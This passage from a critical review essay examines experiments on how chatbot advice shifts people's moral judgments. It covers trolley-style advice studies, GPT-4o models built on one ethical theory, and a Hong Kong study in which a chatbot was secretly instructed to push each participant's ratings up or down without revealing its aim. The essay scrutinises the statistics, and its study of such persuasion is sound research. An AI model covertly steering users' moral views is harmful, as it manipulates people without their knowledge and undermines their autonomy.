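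Wolff suggests that an argument for sacrificing someone puts people off by drawing attention to the harm. The study can't test this, because all the advice came with reasons. In the second experiment by Krügel and colleagues, approval of the push was slightly lower when the advice in favour included an argument (for ChatGPT, 70% with an argument and 77% without). This fits Wolff's explanation, but the difference could be due to chance. Another possible explanation is that people distrust advisers who endorse a sacrifice, as Myers and Everett found in Britain. The study's result is also harder to interpret because two of the eight cases in the analysis had no moral content, and it isn't clear what a rule-based choice between a train and a bus would be.

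The effect was also much smaller than the American ones. Participants followed the AI's advice 54.8% of the time, but because the direction of the advice was random, people who ignored it would still have matched it about half the time. This rate implies a gap of about 10 percentage points between people advised one way and people advised the other. For ChatGPT's reasoned advice in the two footbridge experiments by Krügel and colleagues, the gaps were 38 and 43 points. Wolff phrased the advice as cautious suggestions, whereas Krügel and colleagues chose answers for their second experiment that contained a clear recommendation. This difference in wording may help explain the smaller effect, as may differences between the cases and the participants.

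A second study by Wolff suggests that not all unwelcome advice is as weak as outcome-based advice. It used 20 everyday conflicts between helping someone and looking after oneself, with 754 participants. Without advice, a typical participant made the selfish choice about 37% of the time. AI advice to be selfish raised this to about 50%, and AI advice to be generous lowered it to about 31%. Advice attributed to other people had similar effects. So a short text could push people towards the less admirable option, at least when nobody died and the consequences of choosing it were modest.

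Ikeda's study and the one by Tamura and colleagues both measured trust in AI, but it didn't predict who would change their answer in either. Uncertainty was a better predictor. In Ikeda's study, the people who changed tended to be those who find decisions difficult and keep going back over them, and Tamura and colleagues found more reversals among people who had found the case hard. Ikeda's evidence on this point is weaker because it counts people as influenced only if they said they would have answered differently without the advice, and the first experiment by Krügel and colleagues gives good reason to doubt such reports.

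### Who counts in the results

Krügel and colleagues recruited 1,851 people for their first experiment and analysed 767 (41%). They dropped everyone who failed either of two questions at the end, which asked who had given the advice and which side it had taken. They had registered this rule in advance, so they did not choose it to improve the results. The rule was also sensible, because people who never noticed that the advice came from ChatGPT can't show how the name affects readers.

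The questions used to exclude participants came after the advice. People who skimmed the screenshot were less likely to remember it and probably also less likely to follow it, so removing them makes the advice look more persuasive than it was for the average person who saw it. If the excluded 59% had not responded to the advice at all, the 38-point gap in the footbridge case would shrink to about 16 points across everyone recruited. That assumption is pessimistic, because someone might follow the advice and then forget who gave it.

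The exclusions can also undo some of the benefit of random assignment. Someone who rejected the advice might later misremember it as agreeing with them and be excluded, while someone who followed it would have no such reason to misremember it. The second experiment may have lost more people from one group than the other. Of the 1,269 people who passed the questions, 681 had read advice to push and 588 had read advice not to. If the researchers assigned equal numbers to each, that difference is larger than chance would usually produce, and the two groups may no longer have been comparable.

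Researchers can avoid the problem by analysing everyone they assigned, including people who don't remember the advice. Ikeda did this with all 1,814 people and still found an effect in the switch case. So the exclusions can't fully explain why fixed advice appears to work, but they may partly explain why the effects in the American experiments were so large.

### A rare dilemma and no chance to answer back

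Most people have never had to decide whether to push a stranger off a bridge, and few have a settled view about it. They may take advice on such a question more readily than advice on whether to lie to a friend, where they have years of experience and will face the consequences. The everyday conflicts in Wolff's study are closer to what people bring to a chatbot, but they are still hypothetical. All these experiments measured judgments within minutes of the advice, and none included a follow-up a week later to test whether the new answer had lasted.

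Krügel and colleagues tested six texts in their first experiment and two in their second, so the evidence is narrower than the number of participants might suggest. Having a thousand people read the same paragraph can give a precise estimate of its effect, but not of the effect other paragraphs would have. If one of the two texts in the second experiment was unusually clear or clumsy, the results would reflect that.

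The text also stays the same when a reader objects to it, for example because she thinks the five workers accepted some risk when they took the job, while the man on the bridge agreed to nothing. She may stop reading, or read on and still disagree. Wolff counts it as a weakness of the first study that its advice could not adapt to what participants valued or how they reasoned. Tamura and colleagues showed each person an argument against their own answer, but they had prepared only one argument for each side. Someone who rejected the push because it was murder therefore watched the same video as someone who doubted that it would stop the trolley.

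## Talking through moral dilemmas with a model built on one ethical theory

A live chatbot can answer each person's objections. In an April 2026 preprint, Lyu and colleagues had participants discuss 20 dilemmas with a chatbot and judge each case afterwards. They built two versions from GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024. One reasoned from deontological principles and the other from utilitarian ones, and they ran a validation study to confirm that each kept to its theory.

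Each dilemma had its own survey page with a built-in chatbot. Participants read the case, exchanged messages with the model, and then decided alone whether the harmful act was appropriate. The conversations were short. In the first experiment, 124 people produced 6,106 exchanges, or about two and a half per person on each dilemma, enough to raise an objection and get a reply but not much more. Over the whole session, though, each person had about 50 exchanges with a model whose arguments always came from the same theory, which is far more advice than anyone received in the static studies.

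Lyu and colleagues say their models did not try to persuade participants about any policy. They don't say in the main text whether they instructed the models to win people over on the dilemmas or only to reason from the assigned theory. This affects how far the results apply outside the experiment. Lyu and colleagues are worried about the situation where a company gives a chatbot a set of principles without wanting to persuade customers to adopt them. If they told their models to persuade, the experiments would be closer to the one in Hong Kong, where Teng and colleagues instructed a chatbot to push ratings up or down.

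### Two scores from twenty answers

Lyu and colleagues estimated each person's two moral inclinations with process dissociation. Memory researchers developed the method, and Conway and Gawronski (2013) applied it to moral dilemmas in *Deontological and utilitarian inclinations in moral decision making*. Before that, psychologists mostly counted how often people accepted a harmful act for the greater good, and called a high count utilitarian. This count can be misleading. *The Process Dissociation of Moral Judgments*, by Conway, describes a study in which people with more psychopathic traits gave more of these "utilitarian" answers. Process dissociation showed that they objected less to causing harm but did not care more than others about good outcomes.

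The method needs two versions of each dilemma. *Deontological Dilemma Response Tendencies and Sensorimotor Representations of Harm to Others* (Christov-Moore, Conway and Iacoboni, 2017) gives both versions of the crying-baby case. In one, soldiers will murder a group of hidden townspeople if they hear a baby crying, and someone could save the group by smothering the baby. Researchers call this version incongruent because a rule against killing and a concern for outcomes lead to different answers. In the congruent version, the soldiers would only force the townspeople to do hard labour, so the rule and the outcomes both favour sparing the baby.

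The calculation assumes that people reach each answer in one of three ways. With probability U, they go by outcomes. If they don't, then with probability D they refuse to cause harm. If neither consideration decides the matter, they accept the harm. In a congruent case, people who go by outcomes and people who refuse to cause harm both reject the act, so

P(reject, congruent) = U + (1 − U) × D.

In an incongruent case, people who go by outcomes accept the act, and only the refusal to cause harm leads to rejection:

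P(reject, incongruent) = (1 − U) × D.

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives U, and dividing the second by (1 − U) gives D:

U = P(reject, congruent) − P(reject, incongruent)

D = P(reject, incongruent) / (1 − U)

Say a woman rejects the harm in 9 of the 10 congruent cases and 6 of the 10 incongruent ones. Her U is 0.90 − 0.60 = 0.30, and her D is 0.60 / 0.70 = 0.86. After talking with the outcome-based model, she still rejects the harm in 9 congruent cases but in only 4 incongruent ones. Her U rises to 0.50, and her D falls slightly, to 0.40 / 0.50 = 0.80. By these measures, she gives more weight to outcomes than before and is nearly as reluctant to cause harm.

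There is good evidence that the two scores measure different things. Conway and Gawronski found that giving people a second mental task at the same time lowered U but not D, while encouraging empathy raised D but not U. *Effects of Instrumentality and Personal Force on Deontological and Utilitarian Inclinations* (Ludwig, Reisenzein and Hiemisch, 2020) cites a meta-analysis of 40 studies in which the correlation between the scores was only 0.10.

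The meaning of D is less certain. Ludwig and colleagues note that a high D may come from a gut aversion to harm or from deliberate use of a moral principle. Conway, Dawtry and colleagues (2024) go further in *Is It Fair to Kill One to Save Five?*, treating both scores as patterns in people's answers that may have several causes.

The formula also gives no D score for someone whose answers are wholly utilitarian. If she rejects all 10 congruent harms and none of the incongruent ones, her U is 1 and her D is 0 / 0, which is undefined. Outcomes decide all her answers, so none shows how she would answer when they don't. Lyu and colleagues excluded one such person from their first experiment and four from their second. The person in the first experiment had talked with a model two weeks earlier. The paper doesn't report which groups the other four were in, and some or all of them may have been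 in the control group, which did not chat. If any of the five had talked with the utilitarian model, the exclusions may have removed people it strongly influenced, and the results would slightly understate its effect.

D becomes unreliable well before that point. Someone who rejects all 10 congruent harms but only one incongruent harm has a U of 0.90 and a D of 1.00, the highest possible score for refusing to cause harm, despite accepting 9 of the 10 incongruent harms. Accepting one congruent harm as well would lower their D to 0.50. In both experiments, D scores varied more among people who had talked with the utilitarian model than in any other group, as we would expect if many of those scores depended on one or two answers. Lyu and colleagues report that this model did not significantly change deontological inclination, but D, their measure of it, was least reliable for the people who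 had talked with this model.

### How large the shift was and how much of it lasted

The first experiment had three sessions. Participants judged the 20 dilemmas alone, came back a week later to discuss and judge them with one of the two models, and judged them alone again two weeks after that. Lyu and colleagues give average scores in standardised units, where 0 is the overall average and each unit is one standard deviation.

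| Model and inclination | Before | Right after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based model, deontological | −0.23 | 0.60 | 0.37 |
| Rule-based model, utilitarian | −0.18 | −0.34 | −0.33 |
| Outcome-based model, deontological | −0.25 | −0.30 | −0.15 |
| Outcome-based model, utilitarian | −0.24 | 0.60 | 0.44 |

Each model raised participants' inclination toward the theory it was built on by more than 0.8 standard deviations, and neither significantly changed their inclination toward the other theory. Right after the conversations, the two groups differed by a d of 0.90 in deontological inclination and 0.98 in utilitarian inclination. Two weeks later, the differences had shrunk from large to medium by the usual benchmarks, to 0.53 and 0.73.

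Standardised units don't show how many answers people changed. *No Detectable Effects of Chronic Stress on Moral Decision-Making Are Found* reports a standard deviation of 0.28 for utilitarian inclination (U) in a different sample. If U varied about as much here, the gap between the groups right after the conversations was roughly 0.26 on the original scale. That amounts to accepting two or three more of the ten incongruent harms, assuming the congruent answers were the same in both groups.

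Lyu and colleagues say in their abstract that the effects remained strong after two weeks, with "only slight decay". The table supports this for utilitarian inclination, where the gap between the groups shrank from 0.94 to 0.77, keeping 82% of its size. The gap in deontological inclination shrank from 0.90 to 0.52, keeping only 58%. That is more than slight decay, although the remaining gap was still sizeable.

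Part of that loss occurred because deontological inclination rose from −0.30 to −0.15 among people who had talked with the outcome-based model, which narrowed the gap between the groups. People who had talked with the rule-based model kept 0.60 of their 0.83-point rise, or 72%. Lyu and colleagues tested for decay within each group, so they did not count the rise in the outcome-based group.

They also conclude that how long the influence lasts depends on which inclination the model changed, because the decline was statistically significant for deontological inclination (0.23, p = 0.017) but not for utilitarian inclination (0.16, p = 0.116). The two declines are not far apart, though, and one result can be significant and another not without the two differing reliably. The paper doesn't report a direct comparison, and with about 60 people in each group, it would be premature to say that one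 kind of influence lasts longer.

Dropout may also have affected the results. Of the 160 people Lyu and colleagues recruited, 34 (21%) missed at least one session, and the researchers excluded them from every analysis, including the one of the immediate effect. People who quit before the second session can't have biased the comparison, because the researchers had not yet assigned them to a model. But someone who quit later might have done so because they found the model's reasoning repellent, and the people who remained would then look more persuadable than the original sample. The final groups had 60 and 64 people and almost identical starting scores, so there is no sign of a serious imbalance.

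The second experiment took place in a single session, but its final groups were less even in size. The researchers aimed for 100 people per condition and ended with 92 in the rule-based group, 85 in the outcome-based group and 97 in a control group that did not chat. If they assigned 100 to each, the outcome-based group lost 15 people and the control group only 3, a bigger gap than chance would usually produce. The wholly utilitarian respondents account for at most 4 of the 15. The rest failed an attention check, perhaps because discussing 20 dilemmas with a chatbot is more tiring than judging them alone.

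### Judging the cases they had just discussed

Participants judged each dilemma right after discussing it with a model. Lyu and colleagues treat the 20 verdicts as a measure of moral inclination, which should also show up in other cases. But a participant with no general tendency could get the same scores by following the model. If she always accepted the rule-based model's verdict, she would presumably reject all 20 harms and get a U of 0 and a D of 1. If she always accepted the outcome-based model's verdict, she would reject the 10 congruent harms and accept the 10 incongruent ones, like the people the researchers had to exclude. Her scores therefore don't show whether she adopted the theory or deferred to the model on each dilemma.

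The follow-up doesn't settle this, because it used the same 20 dilemmas. Lyu and colleagues consider two weeks long enough to limit the influence of memory, and take the lasting shift as a sign that people had internalized the arguments. But a person can remember deciding to smother the baby in one dilemma without coming to care more about outcomes in general. New dilemmas would have been a better test, because someone who had learned to weigh outcomes more heavily should also do so in cases she never discussed with the model.

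In the second experiment, with 274 participants in the United States, people who had talked with the outcome-based model gave more weight to outcomes (utilitarian inclination) than the control group did (d = 0.67), but were no different in their aversion to harm (deontological inclination). Talking with the rule-based model made people more averse to harm (d = 0.77) and reduced the weight they gave to outcomes by about as much (d = −0.75).

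Lyu and colleagues call each model's influence in the first experiment selective, meaning that it changed one inclination and not the other. This was true of the outcome-based model in both experiments but of the rule-based model only in the first. The formula helps explain why. Suppose the rule-based model persuades the woman who rejects 9 congruent and 6 incongruent harms to reject two more incongruent harms. Her U drops from 0.30 to 0.10, while her D barely rises, from 0.86 to 0.89. Rejecting more harm in cases where rule and outcome conflict therefore mostly lowers her score for concern about outcomes.

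Her D would rise much further if she also rejected the last congruent harm. Rejecting all 10 congruent harms and 8 incongruent ones gives a U of 0.20 and a D of 1.00. Many people accept one or two congruent harms. In *Foreign and Regional Languages Make You Less Deontological*, participants accepted 48.8% of the incongruent harms and 15.9% of the congruent ones. Some of the rule-based model's effect on D may therefore have come from cases where a utilitarian would also have advised rejecting the harm. Reporting separate averages for the two kinds of case would show how much.

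A third chatbot, GPT-4o with no assigned theory, would have been a useful addition. Having people discuss the same 20 dilemmas with it would have shown how much of each shift came from the discussion itself and how much from the theory, and which way an unmodified model pushes people.

Even so, the experiments provide strong evidence that the two models changed people's answers in opposite directions, because any general effect of chatting would have applied to both groups. The outcome-based model's success is the more surprising result, because in Wolff's study a few sentences of outcome-based advice had almost no effect on what people chose.

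### From dilemmas to policies

After finishing the 20 cases, participants in the second experiment imagined that their local government was considering 11 new policies on topics outside the dilemmas. They rated each one from 1 to 7 for how much they agreed with it and how likely they were to vote for it. The researchers expected the rule-based model to make people oppose new policies, because people who are wary of doing wrong may prefer to leave things as they are.

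The researchers tested this with a mediation analysis, which estimates how much one variable affects another through a third. They estimated how much the rule-based model changed support for each policy by raising deontological inclination. The table shows this indirect effect in points on the 7-point scales.

| New policy | Agreement | Voting intention |
|---|---|---|
| Full freedom of choice on abortion | −0.52 | −0.50 |
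| Mandatory vaccination | −0.44 | −0.45 |
| Compulsory organ donation after death | −0.43 | −0.36 |
| Legal and regulated prostitution | −0.32 | −0.33 |
| All interrogation methods for terrorists, including torture | −0.31 | −0.27 |
| Government surveillance | −0.29 | −0.23 |
| Compulsory military service | −0.24 | −0.22 |
| Legal euthanasia | −0.22 | −0.24 |
| Enforced quarantine | −0.22 | −0.24 |
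| Ban on private firearms | −0.22 | −0.26 |
| Death penalty | −0.20 | −0.30 |

All 22 figures are negative, and all are statistically significant except the one for agreement with the death penalty. For the outcome-based model, none of the 22 indirect effects through utilitarian inclination was significant. Lyu and colleagues conclude that a chatbot can change people's political views without mentioning politics, by changing the moral outlook they use to judge policies.

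Indirect effects alone are not enough to support that conclusion. An indirect effect is the product of two numbers. The first is how much the model raised deontological inclination, which is a sound causal estimate because participants were randomly assigned. The rule-based group scored 0.63 higher than the control group. The second is the association between deontological inclination and support for the policy among people who had the same kind of session. For abortion, this number must be roughly −0.8, because the indirect effect is about −0.5 (0.63 × −0.8). This means that people who scored one unit higher in deontological inclination rated abortion freedom about 0.8 points lower.

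The researchers did not assign anyone a deontological inclination directly, so the second number is only a correlation. Religious participants, for example, may have been more likely than others, even before the experiment, to reject harm in the dilemmas and to oppose abortion. If the rule-based model had changed everyone's answers to the dilemmas but nobody's opinion on abortion, the groups would still differ by 0.63 in deontological inclination, people with a higher score would still be more opposed to abortion, and multiplying the two numbers would produce the same indirect effect of about −0.5.

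The total effect would show whether this had happened. It is the difference in average support for a policy between people who talked with the rule-based model and people who didn't, and random assignment protects all of it from confounding. It is the sum of the indirect effect through deontological inclination, the indirect effect through utilitarian inclination, and a direct effect that covers everything else. In the imaginary case, the total is zero because the other two parts cancel the −0.5. The paper's main text reports neither the total effects nor the groups' average policy ratings. Without them, the 21 significant results are compatible with either a real change in political views or no change.

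The same reasoning applies to the outcome-based model. It clearly raised utilitarian inclination, but that inclination had little connection with people's views on these policies, so the indirect effects were close to zero. The researchers had expected this. The model could still have changed people's political views in some other way.

Some of the significant results are also fragile. The 95% interval for agreement with the firearms ban has an upper bound of −0.0003, and the one for voting for military service has an upper bound of −0.001. A few different answers could have made either interval include zero. The effects for abortion, vaccination and organ donation are well away from zero.

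The policies may also overlap with the dilemmas. Lyu and colleagues took their method from Conway and Gawronski, whose dilemmas include one about torturing a person to stop a bomb. *Foreign and Regional Languages Make You Less Deontological* used an abortion dilemma in the same kind of test. If Lyu and colleagues used these dilemmas too, participants discussed torture and abortion with a chatbot shortly before rating policies on both. Without changing participants' general moral outlook, those conversations could then have directly changed their ratings of both policies, including abortion, which has the largest indirect effect in the table.

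An abortion dilemma could also distort the calculation. In the language study, 78.5% of participants accepted abortion even in the congruent version, where it would only avoid a possible social and economic burden, so the researchers dropped the case from their analysis. In a set of dilemmas that kept it, a typical participant might reject 9 congruent harms and accept the abortion. If the rule-based model persuaded her to reject the abortion too, her D could rise from 0.86 to 1.00, and she would probably also give abortion freedom a lower rating. The analysis would then count her view of abortion twice, once as a moral inclination and once as the political opinion that the inclination was supposed to have changed.

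### A rule against harm or a preference for doing nothing

A moral rule can't easily explain why the indirect effects were negative for every policy. A rule against harming people would count against torture and the death penalty, but it seems odd that it would also count against a quarantine or a ban on private guns, which are meant to protect people. Someone with a strong sense of duty might well think that healthy citizens have a duty to be vaccinated. The researchers described all 11 policies as new, which is the only thing the policies clearly share, so a person who prefers not to change anything would oppose them all.

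Lyu and colleagues count a preference for inaction as part of deontological thinking, but other psychologists think it should be measured separately. In process dissociation, the harmful option always requires acting, such as smothering a baby, so a person who follows a rule against harm gives the same answer as a person who would rather not act. Gawronski and colleagues introduced the CNI model in *Consequences, norms, and generalized inaction in moral dilemmas* (2017) to tell the two apart. It estimates sensitivity to consequences (C), sensitivity to moral norms (N), and a general preference for inaction (I).

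To estimate all three, researchers need dilemmas in which the moral rule sometimes forbids acting and sometimes requires it. For example, a soldier might have to decide whether to torture a prisoner, or whether to stop a colleague who is doing so. Someone who follows a rule against torture will refuse in the first case and intervene in the second. Someone who prefers inaction will do nothing in either. Researchers also vary whether acting would lead to a better or a worse outcome, which makes four versions of each dilemma.

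The model assumes that people go by consequences with probability C. If they don't, they follow the rule with probability N. If neither decides the matter, they choose inaction with probability I. When acting would lead to the better outcome, the chance that someone does nothing is therefore

(1 − C) × N + (1 − C) × (1 − N) × I if the rule forbids acting, and

(1 − C) × (1 − N) × I if the rule requires acting.

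The second expression lacks the first term, because following the rule now means acting. Subtracting the second expression from the first expression leaves (1 − C) × N, the part that comes from following the rule.

Process dissociation uses only the cases in which the rule forbids acting. On the CNI model's assumptions, its D score therefore combines the other two quantities:

D = N + (1 − N) × I.

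Suppose someone has an N of 0.2 and an I of 0.5, which gives a D of 0.6. If a chatbot convinces her to take moral rules more seriously and her N rises to 0.6, her D becomes 0.8. If the chatbot only makes her more reluctant to act and her I rises to 0.75, her D also becomes 0.8. Lyu and colleagues would record the same increase in deontological inclination in both cases, but in the second case she cares no more about moral rules than before.

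*Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making* compared several models with a representative sample of 285 people in the United States, and found that the models had a stronger bias towards inaction in moral dilemmas than the people did. If GPT-4o shares this bias, the rule-based version may have passed on some reluctance to act along with its principles. This is speculative, since the instructions Lyu and colleagues gave their models could have weakened or strengthened the bias.

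Jonathan Baron and Geoffrey Goodwin rejected the CNI model because they objected to its assumptions and its dilemmas, and doubted whether its findings hold up when researchers specify the model differently. Gawronski, Conway and colleagues defended it in *On the validity of the CNI model of moral decision-making* (2020). Conway had earlier helped bring process dissociation, an older approach, to moral dilemmas. In *Consequences, norms, and inaction* (2021), Baron and Goodwin acknowledged that the reply made several useful points, and agreed that the model's main contribution was to separate two possible influences on people's answers to the usual dilemmas.

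In Lyu and colleagues' dilemmas, a person who rejects the harm always does nothing, so the problem with D remains whoever is right about the CNI model. Researchers could repeat the experiment with dilemmas in which a moral rule sometimes requires action. It would be simpler to reword half of the policies as repeals. For example, someone following a rule against killing should support a proposal to abolish the death penalty, while someone who dislikes change should oppose it.

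## Talking about everyday wrongdoing with a chatbot told to shift the rating

Lyu and colleagues chose each model's theory in advance, so a participant's own opinions had no effect on which way the model pushed. In the Hong Kong experiment, Teng and colleagues instead gave the chatbot each participant's first rating and told it to push high ratings down and low ratings up. Their preprint, also from April 2026, uses eight cases of everyday wrongdoing, none of which involves a death. The cases include the manager who promotes his relative, a man who loudly tells his wife that her dinner tastes awful, a teacher who hits a student's hand with a ruler for falling asleep, and a judge who takes on a friend's criminal case.

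### Eight five-minute conversations

The eight rounds took place in a quiet laboratory room. In each, participants had 13 seconds to rate how immoral the act was, from 1 to 9, and 8 seconds to rate how much punishment it deserved. They then talked with the chatbot for five minutes and rated the case again. Participants spoke in Chinese, and the chatbot, which ran on ByteDance's Doubao model, replied in text so that tone of voice couldn't influence them. The experimenter didn't understand Chinese and told participants this so they could talk without worrying what a listener might think.

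In four of the rounds, the conversation was about the case. The researchers instructed the chatbot to lower any rating above 5, raise any rating below 5, and pick a direction at random if it was exactly 5. To lower a rating, the chatbot would bring up mitigating points such as motives, outside pressure or the chance of putting things right. To raise one, it would bring up foreseeable harm, irreversible consequences or the duties of a role. It had to do this through questions and comparisons, without judging the participant or revealing which way it was pushing. For example, it might ask someone who had rated the manager at 7 whether the manager's family had pressured him.

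In the other four rounds, participants chatted with the same model about a neutral topic between the two ratings. After 14 to 16 days, 47 of the 53 participants rated all eight cases again online.

### How far the ratings moved

The table gives average immorality ratings for the 47 people who completed the follow-up.

| Conversation | People | Before | Right after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
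| Pushed toward a stricter rating | 26 | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Pushed toward a more lenient rating | Same 26 | 7.49 | 7.10 | 6.97 |
| Neutral topic | Same 26 | 5.40 | 5.40 | 5.37 |
| Pushed toward a more lenient rating | All 47 | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Neutral topic | All 47 | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

All 47 had rated at least one of their four steered cases above 5, but only 26 had rated at least one below 5, so the evidence for the stricter direction comes from just over half. For some of the 26, the average may be based on a single case.

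Right after the conversations, ratings had risen by 1.25 points when the chatbot was told to make them stricter and fallen by half a point when it was told to make them more lenient (0.39 among the 26). A half-point fall is equivalent to half the ratings dropping by one point and the rest not changing. On average, people stayed on the side of the scale where they had started, judging the acts they had first rated leniently somewhat worse and those they had rated harshly slightly less bad.

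Punishment ratings shifted less reliably. When the chatbot pushed for a stricter view, the average punishment rating rose from 3.23 to 3.94 right after the conversation and 4.25 two weeks later, but only the later increase was statistically significant. When it pushed for leniency, the average fell from 6.52 to 6.35 and then 6.23, and neither change was significant. Teng and colleagues point out that they told the chatbot to target immorality, not punishment, and that punishment is a separate response built on earlier judgments. This is plausible, but the sample is also too small to show that punishment was unaffected, and the initial rise of 0.71 points among 26 people could be real even though it wasn't significant.

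### Why extreme ratings drift back

The chatbot's direction depended on the first rating, which makes regression to the mean a serious problem. Suppose 90 people all have the same settled view of the manager, a 6, but their answers vary, so that on any occasion 30 of them answer 4, 30 answer 6 and 30 answer 8. The 60 who first answer above 5 average 7. If they rate the manager again with nothing happening in between, their answers will split evenly among 4, 6 and 8 and average 6. The 30 who first answered 4 will also average 6 the second time.

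The first group has dropped by one point and the second has risen by two, although nobody's view has changed. A chatbot told to lower the high ratings and raise the low ones would appear to have succeeded with both groups, even if it had discussed only an unrelated topic. Real ratings are steadier than these, so they would drift less, but in the same directions. Regression to the mean would also make the same people both stricter and more lenient, the pattern Teng and colleagues cite to argue that the chatbot must have caused the changes.

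Researchers have mistaken regression to the mean for social influence before. Yu and Chen (2015), in *The need to control for regression to the mean in social psychology*, re-examined a popular experiment in which people rate faces, see how a group rated them, and later rate them again. They told 13 students that the group's ratings were on the screen but invisible. Half an hour later, the students' ratings seemed to have moved toward the group ratings they had never seen. A computer had set each group rating above or below the student's own, and faces with high first ratings were more likely to get a lower group rating. High ratings tend to fall the second time anyway, so the change looked like conformity. The apparent effect disappeared when Yu and Chen compared faces with similar first ratings.

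Influence can also be real but smaller than it looks. Schnuerch, Schnuerch and Gibbons (2015), in *Assessing and correcting for regression toward the mean in deviance-induced social conformity*, randomly assigned 54 women either to see the group's ratings or not to see them. Ratings moved toward the group's in both conditions, but significantly more among the women who could see them. Without the women who couldn't see the ratings as a comparison, the researchers would have attributed the whole shift to social influence.

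Moral ratings can drift on their own. In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?* (Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong, 2022), 288 people rated six life-and-death dilemmas on a scale from 1 to 7, then rated them again about a week later, with no attempt at persuasion in between. Participants changed 49% of their ratings, by nearly two points on average, and 14% of ratings crossed the midpoint. The correlation between first and second ratings was 0.66.

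If the ratings in Hong Kong were about that steady, a rough prediction of the drift is

expected later rating = average + 0.66 × (first rating − average).

If we use the average for the neutral rounds as the overall average, the cases that started at 7.48 should drift down to 5.58 + 0.66 × 1.90 = 6.83 without any persuasion, and their actual follow-up rating was 6.81. The cases that started at 3.19 should drift up to 3.94, but they reached 4.67. By this estimate, drift could account for the entire lenient shift after two weeks and about half of the stricter one. The estimate is crude because its correlation comes from different cases and a different scale, but it shows that the follow-up figures need a good comparison group. It applies much less to the ratings people gave right after talking, because someone who rated the manager five minutes ago will probably remember the number.

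### Comparing high ratings with high ratings

The neutral rounds measure drift, but the paper's main comparison doesn't remove that drift. Teng and colleagues calculated a persuasion index, the change in a rating as a share of the first rating. The index counts any move in the chatbot's direction as positive in the steered rounds, but in the neutral rounds it counts rises as positive and falls as negative, whatever the first rating was.

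If the rating for one case drifts from 3 to 4 and the rating for another from 7 to 6, both changes count as successes in the steered rounds, of 33% and 14%, averaging 24%. In the neutral rounds, the same changes count as +33% and −14%, averaging 10%. Drift alone therefore produces a gap of 14 percentage points, without any persuasion. The researchers' reported gap right after the conversations was about 11 points.

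In a supplementary analysis, the researchers addressed regression to the mean by splitting the neutral cases according to the first rating. They could then compare steered and neutral cases that both started above 5, and do the same for those that started below 5. These comparisons are much better because regression to the mean should affect both groups in each one.

Steered ratings changed in both directions immediately after the discussion, while the matching neutral ratings did not change significantly. The difference between them was significant for the push toward stricter ratings (p = 0.008) and, narrowly, for the push toward more lenient ones (p = 0.045). Drift over five minutes therefore can't explain why people rated the cases differently after discussing them.

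The follow-up results are weaker. Between the end of the session and the follow-up two weeks later, neutral ratings that had started above 5 fell significantly (p = 0.005), while the steered ones held roughly steady. The researchers see this as evidence that the persuasion lasted, but the neutral ratings were falling toward the steered ones, which narrowed the gap between them. Persuasion could have worn off during those two weeks while ordinary drift kept the steered ratings low. In the stricter direction, neutral ratings below 5 also rose, though not significantly, and this comparison involved only about 20 people.

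A direct test of whether the change lasts would compare the first rating with the follow-up rating, in steered and neutral cases that started on the same side of the scale. The paper reports this comparison separately for the session and for the two weeks after it, but not for the whole period. Without that test, the evidence is good for an immediate change but only suggestive for a lasting one.

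### A measure of spread in place of an effect size

Teng and colleagues claim that the effect grew stronger over the two weeks. Average ratings moved slightly further in the chatbot's direction, but they found no significant difference between ratings right after the conversation and at follow-up. They base the claim on effect sizes (Cohen's d), which the abstract gives as 0.735 to 1.576 right after the conversations and 1.038 to 2.069 two weeks later. These would be very large effects, and they don't fit the other numbers in the paper.

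The clearest sign is in the persuasion index. When the same people contribute both scores, researchers can calculate d from the test statistic, t, by dividing it by the square root of the number of people, as the university handout *Effect Sizes for t Tests* explains. The immediate comparison has a t of 3.514 and 51 people, so

d = 3.514 / √51 = 0.49.

The paper reports a d of 0.181 at first and 0.413 at the follow-up two weeks later. With a t of 2.081 and 45 people, the follow-up d should be 0.31. The published effect more than doubles over the two weeks, while the recalculated effect falls by over a third.

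The researchers probably reported the standard deviation of the changes instead of d. At follow-up, the average difference in the index was 0.128. If the standard deviation was 0.413, t is 0.128 / 0.413 × √45, or 2.08, which matches. The immediate figure of 0.181 works the same way if the neutral average was −0.002 instead of the published −0.020, an easy mistake to make.

The effect sizes for the immorality ratings also fit this explanation. Dividing each average change by the published "d" gives more believable values.

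| Push and sample | When | Average change | Published "d" | Recalculated d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter, 26 people | Right after | 1.25 | 1.576 | 0.79 |
| Stricter, 26 people | Two weeks later | 1.48 | 2.269 | 0.65 |
| Lenient, 26 people | Right after | 0.39 | 0.735 | 0.54 |
| Lenient, 26 people | Two weeks later | 0.53 | 1.038 | 0.51 |
| Lenient, 47 people | Right after | 0.50 | 0.826 | 0.61 |
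| Lenient, 47 people | Two weeks later | 0.67 | 1.052 | 0.64 |

The abstract gives the standard deviation for the largest follow-up effect as 2.069, but the results section gives 2.269. The abstract's figure is probably a typing error, because recalculating the corrected p-value with 2.269 gives 0.008, as the paper reports, while 2.069 gives about 0.004.

On this reading, the main change over the two weeks was that how far people's ratings had moved varied more from person to person, as we would expect once they had forgotten their earlier answers. The recalculated effects are medium to large by the usual benchmarks and show little or no growth. They measure the change from the first rating without subtracting the drift in the neutral cases, so they are generous estimates of the chatbot's effect.

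### Middling cases and foundational values

The researchers warn in the abstract of "undetected and lasting manipulation of foundational moral values", but they chose cases that people had no strong view on. They asked 42 people online to rate 80 short cases for immorality and for confidence in that judgment, then kept the eight closest to the average on both. Average ratings for these eight, out of 9, were between 4.57 and 4.90 for immorality and between 3.57 and 5.45 for confidence. Average confidence for the manager's case was only 3.90.

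Choosing middling cases made sense because their ratings can move either way, while a case that everyone rates at 9 leaves no room for a stricter view. But the experiment therefore tested judgments that were probably easier to change than most. Someone who is unsure how wrong it is to pass the ball only to close friends may revise her rating after five minutes of questions and still be unwilling to change her mind about cruelty to children.

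Teng and colleagues asked only about the eight original cases. As with Lyu and colleagues' dilemmas, only new cases could show a change in general outlook. For example, someone whose commitment to fairness had weakened should also become more lenient about other kinds of favouritism.

Participants may instead have changed their picture of what happened. The scenario "You see a manager promote his relative despite her poor performance" leaves out why he did it, who lost the job and whether anyone could reverse the decision. The chatbot's instructions covered exactly these details. A participant who now imagines a manager under heavy family pressure can lower her rating without valuing fairness any less, because she is judging a slightly different act. Researchers could check the recorded conversations to see how often the chatbot added such details.

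### What participants noticed

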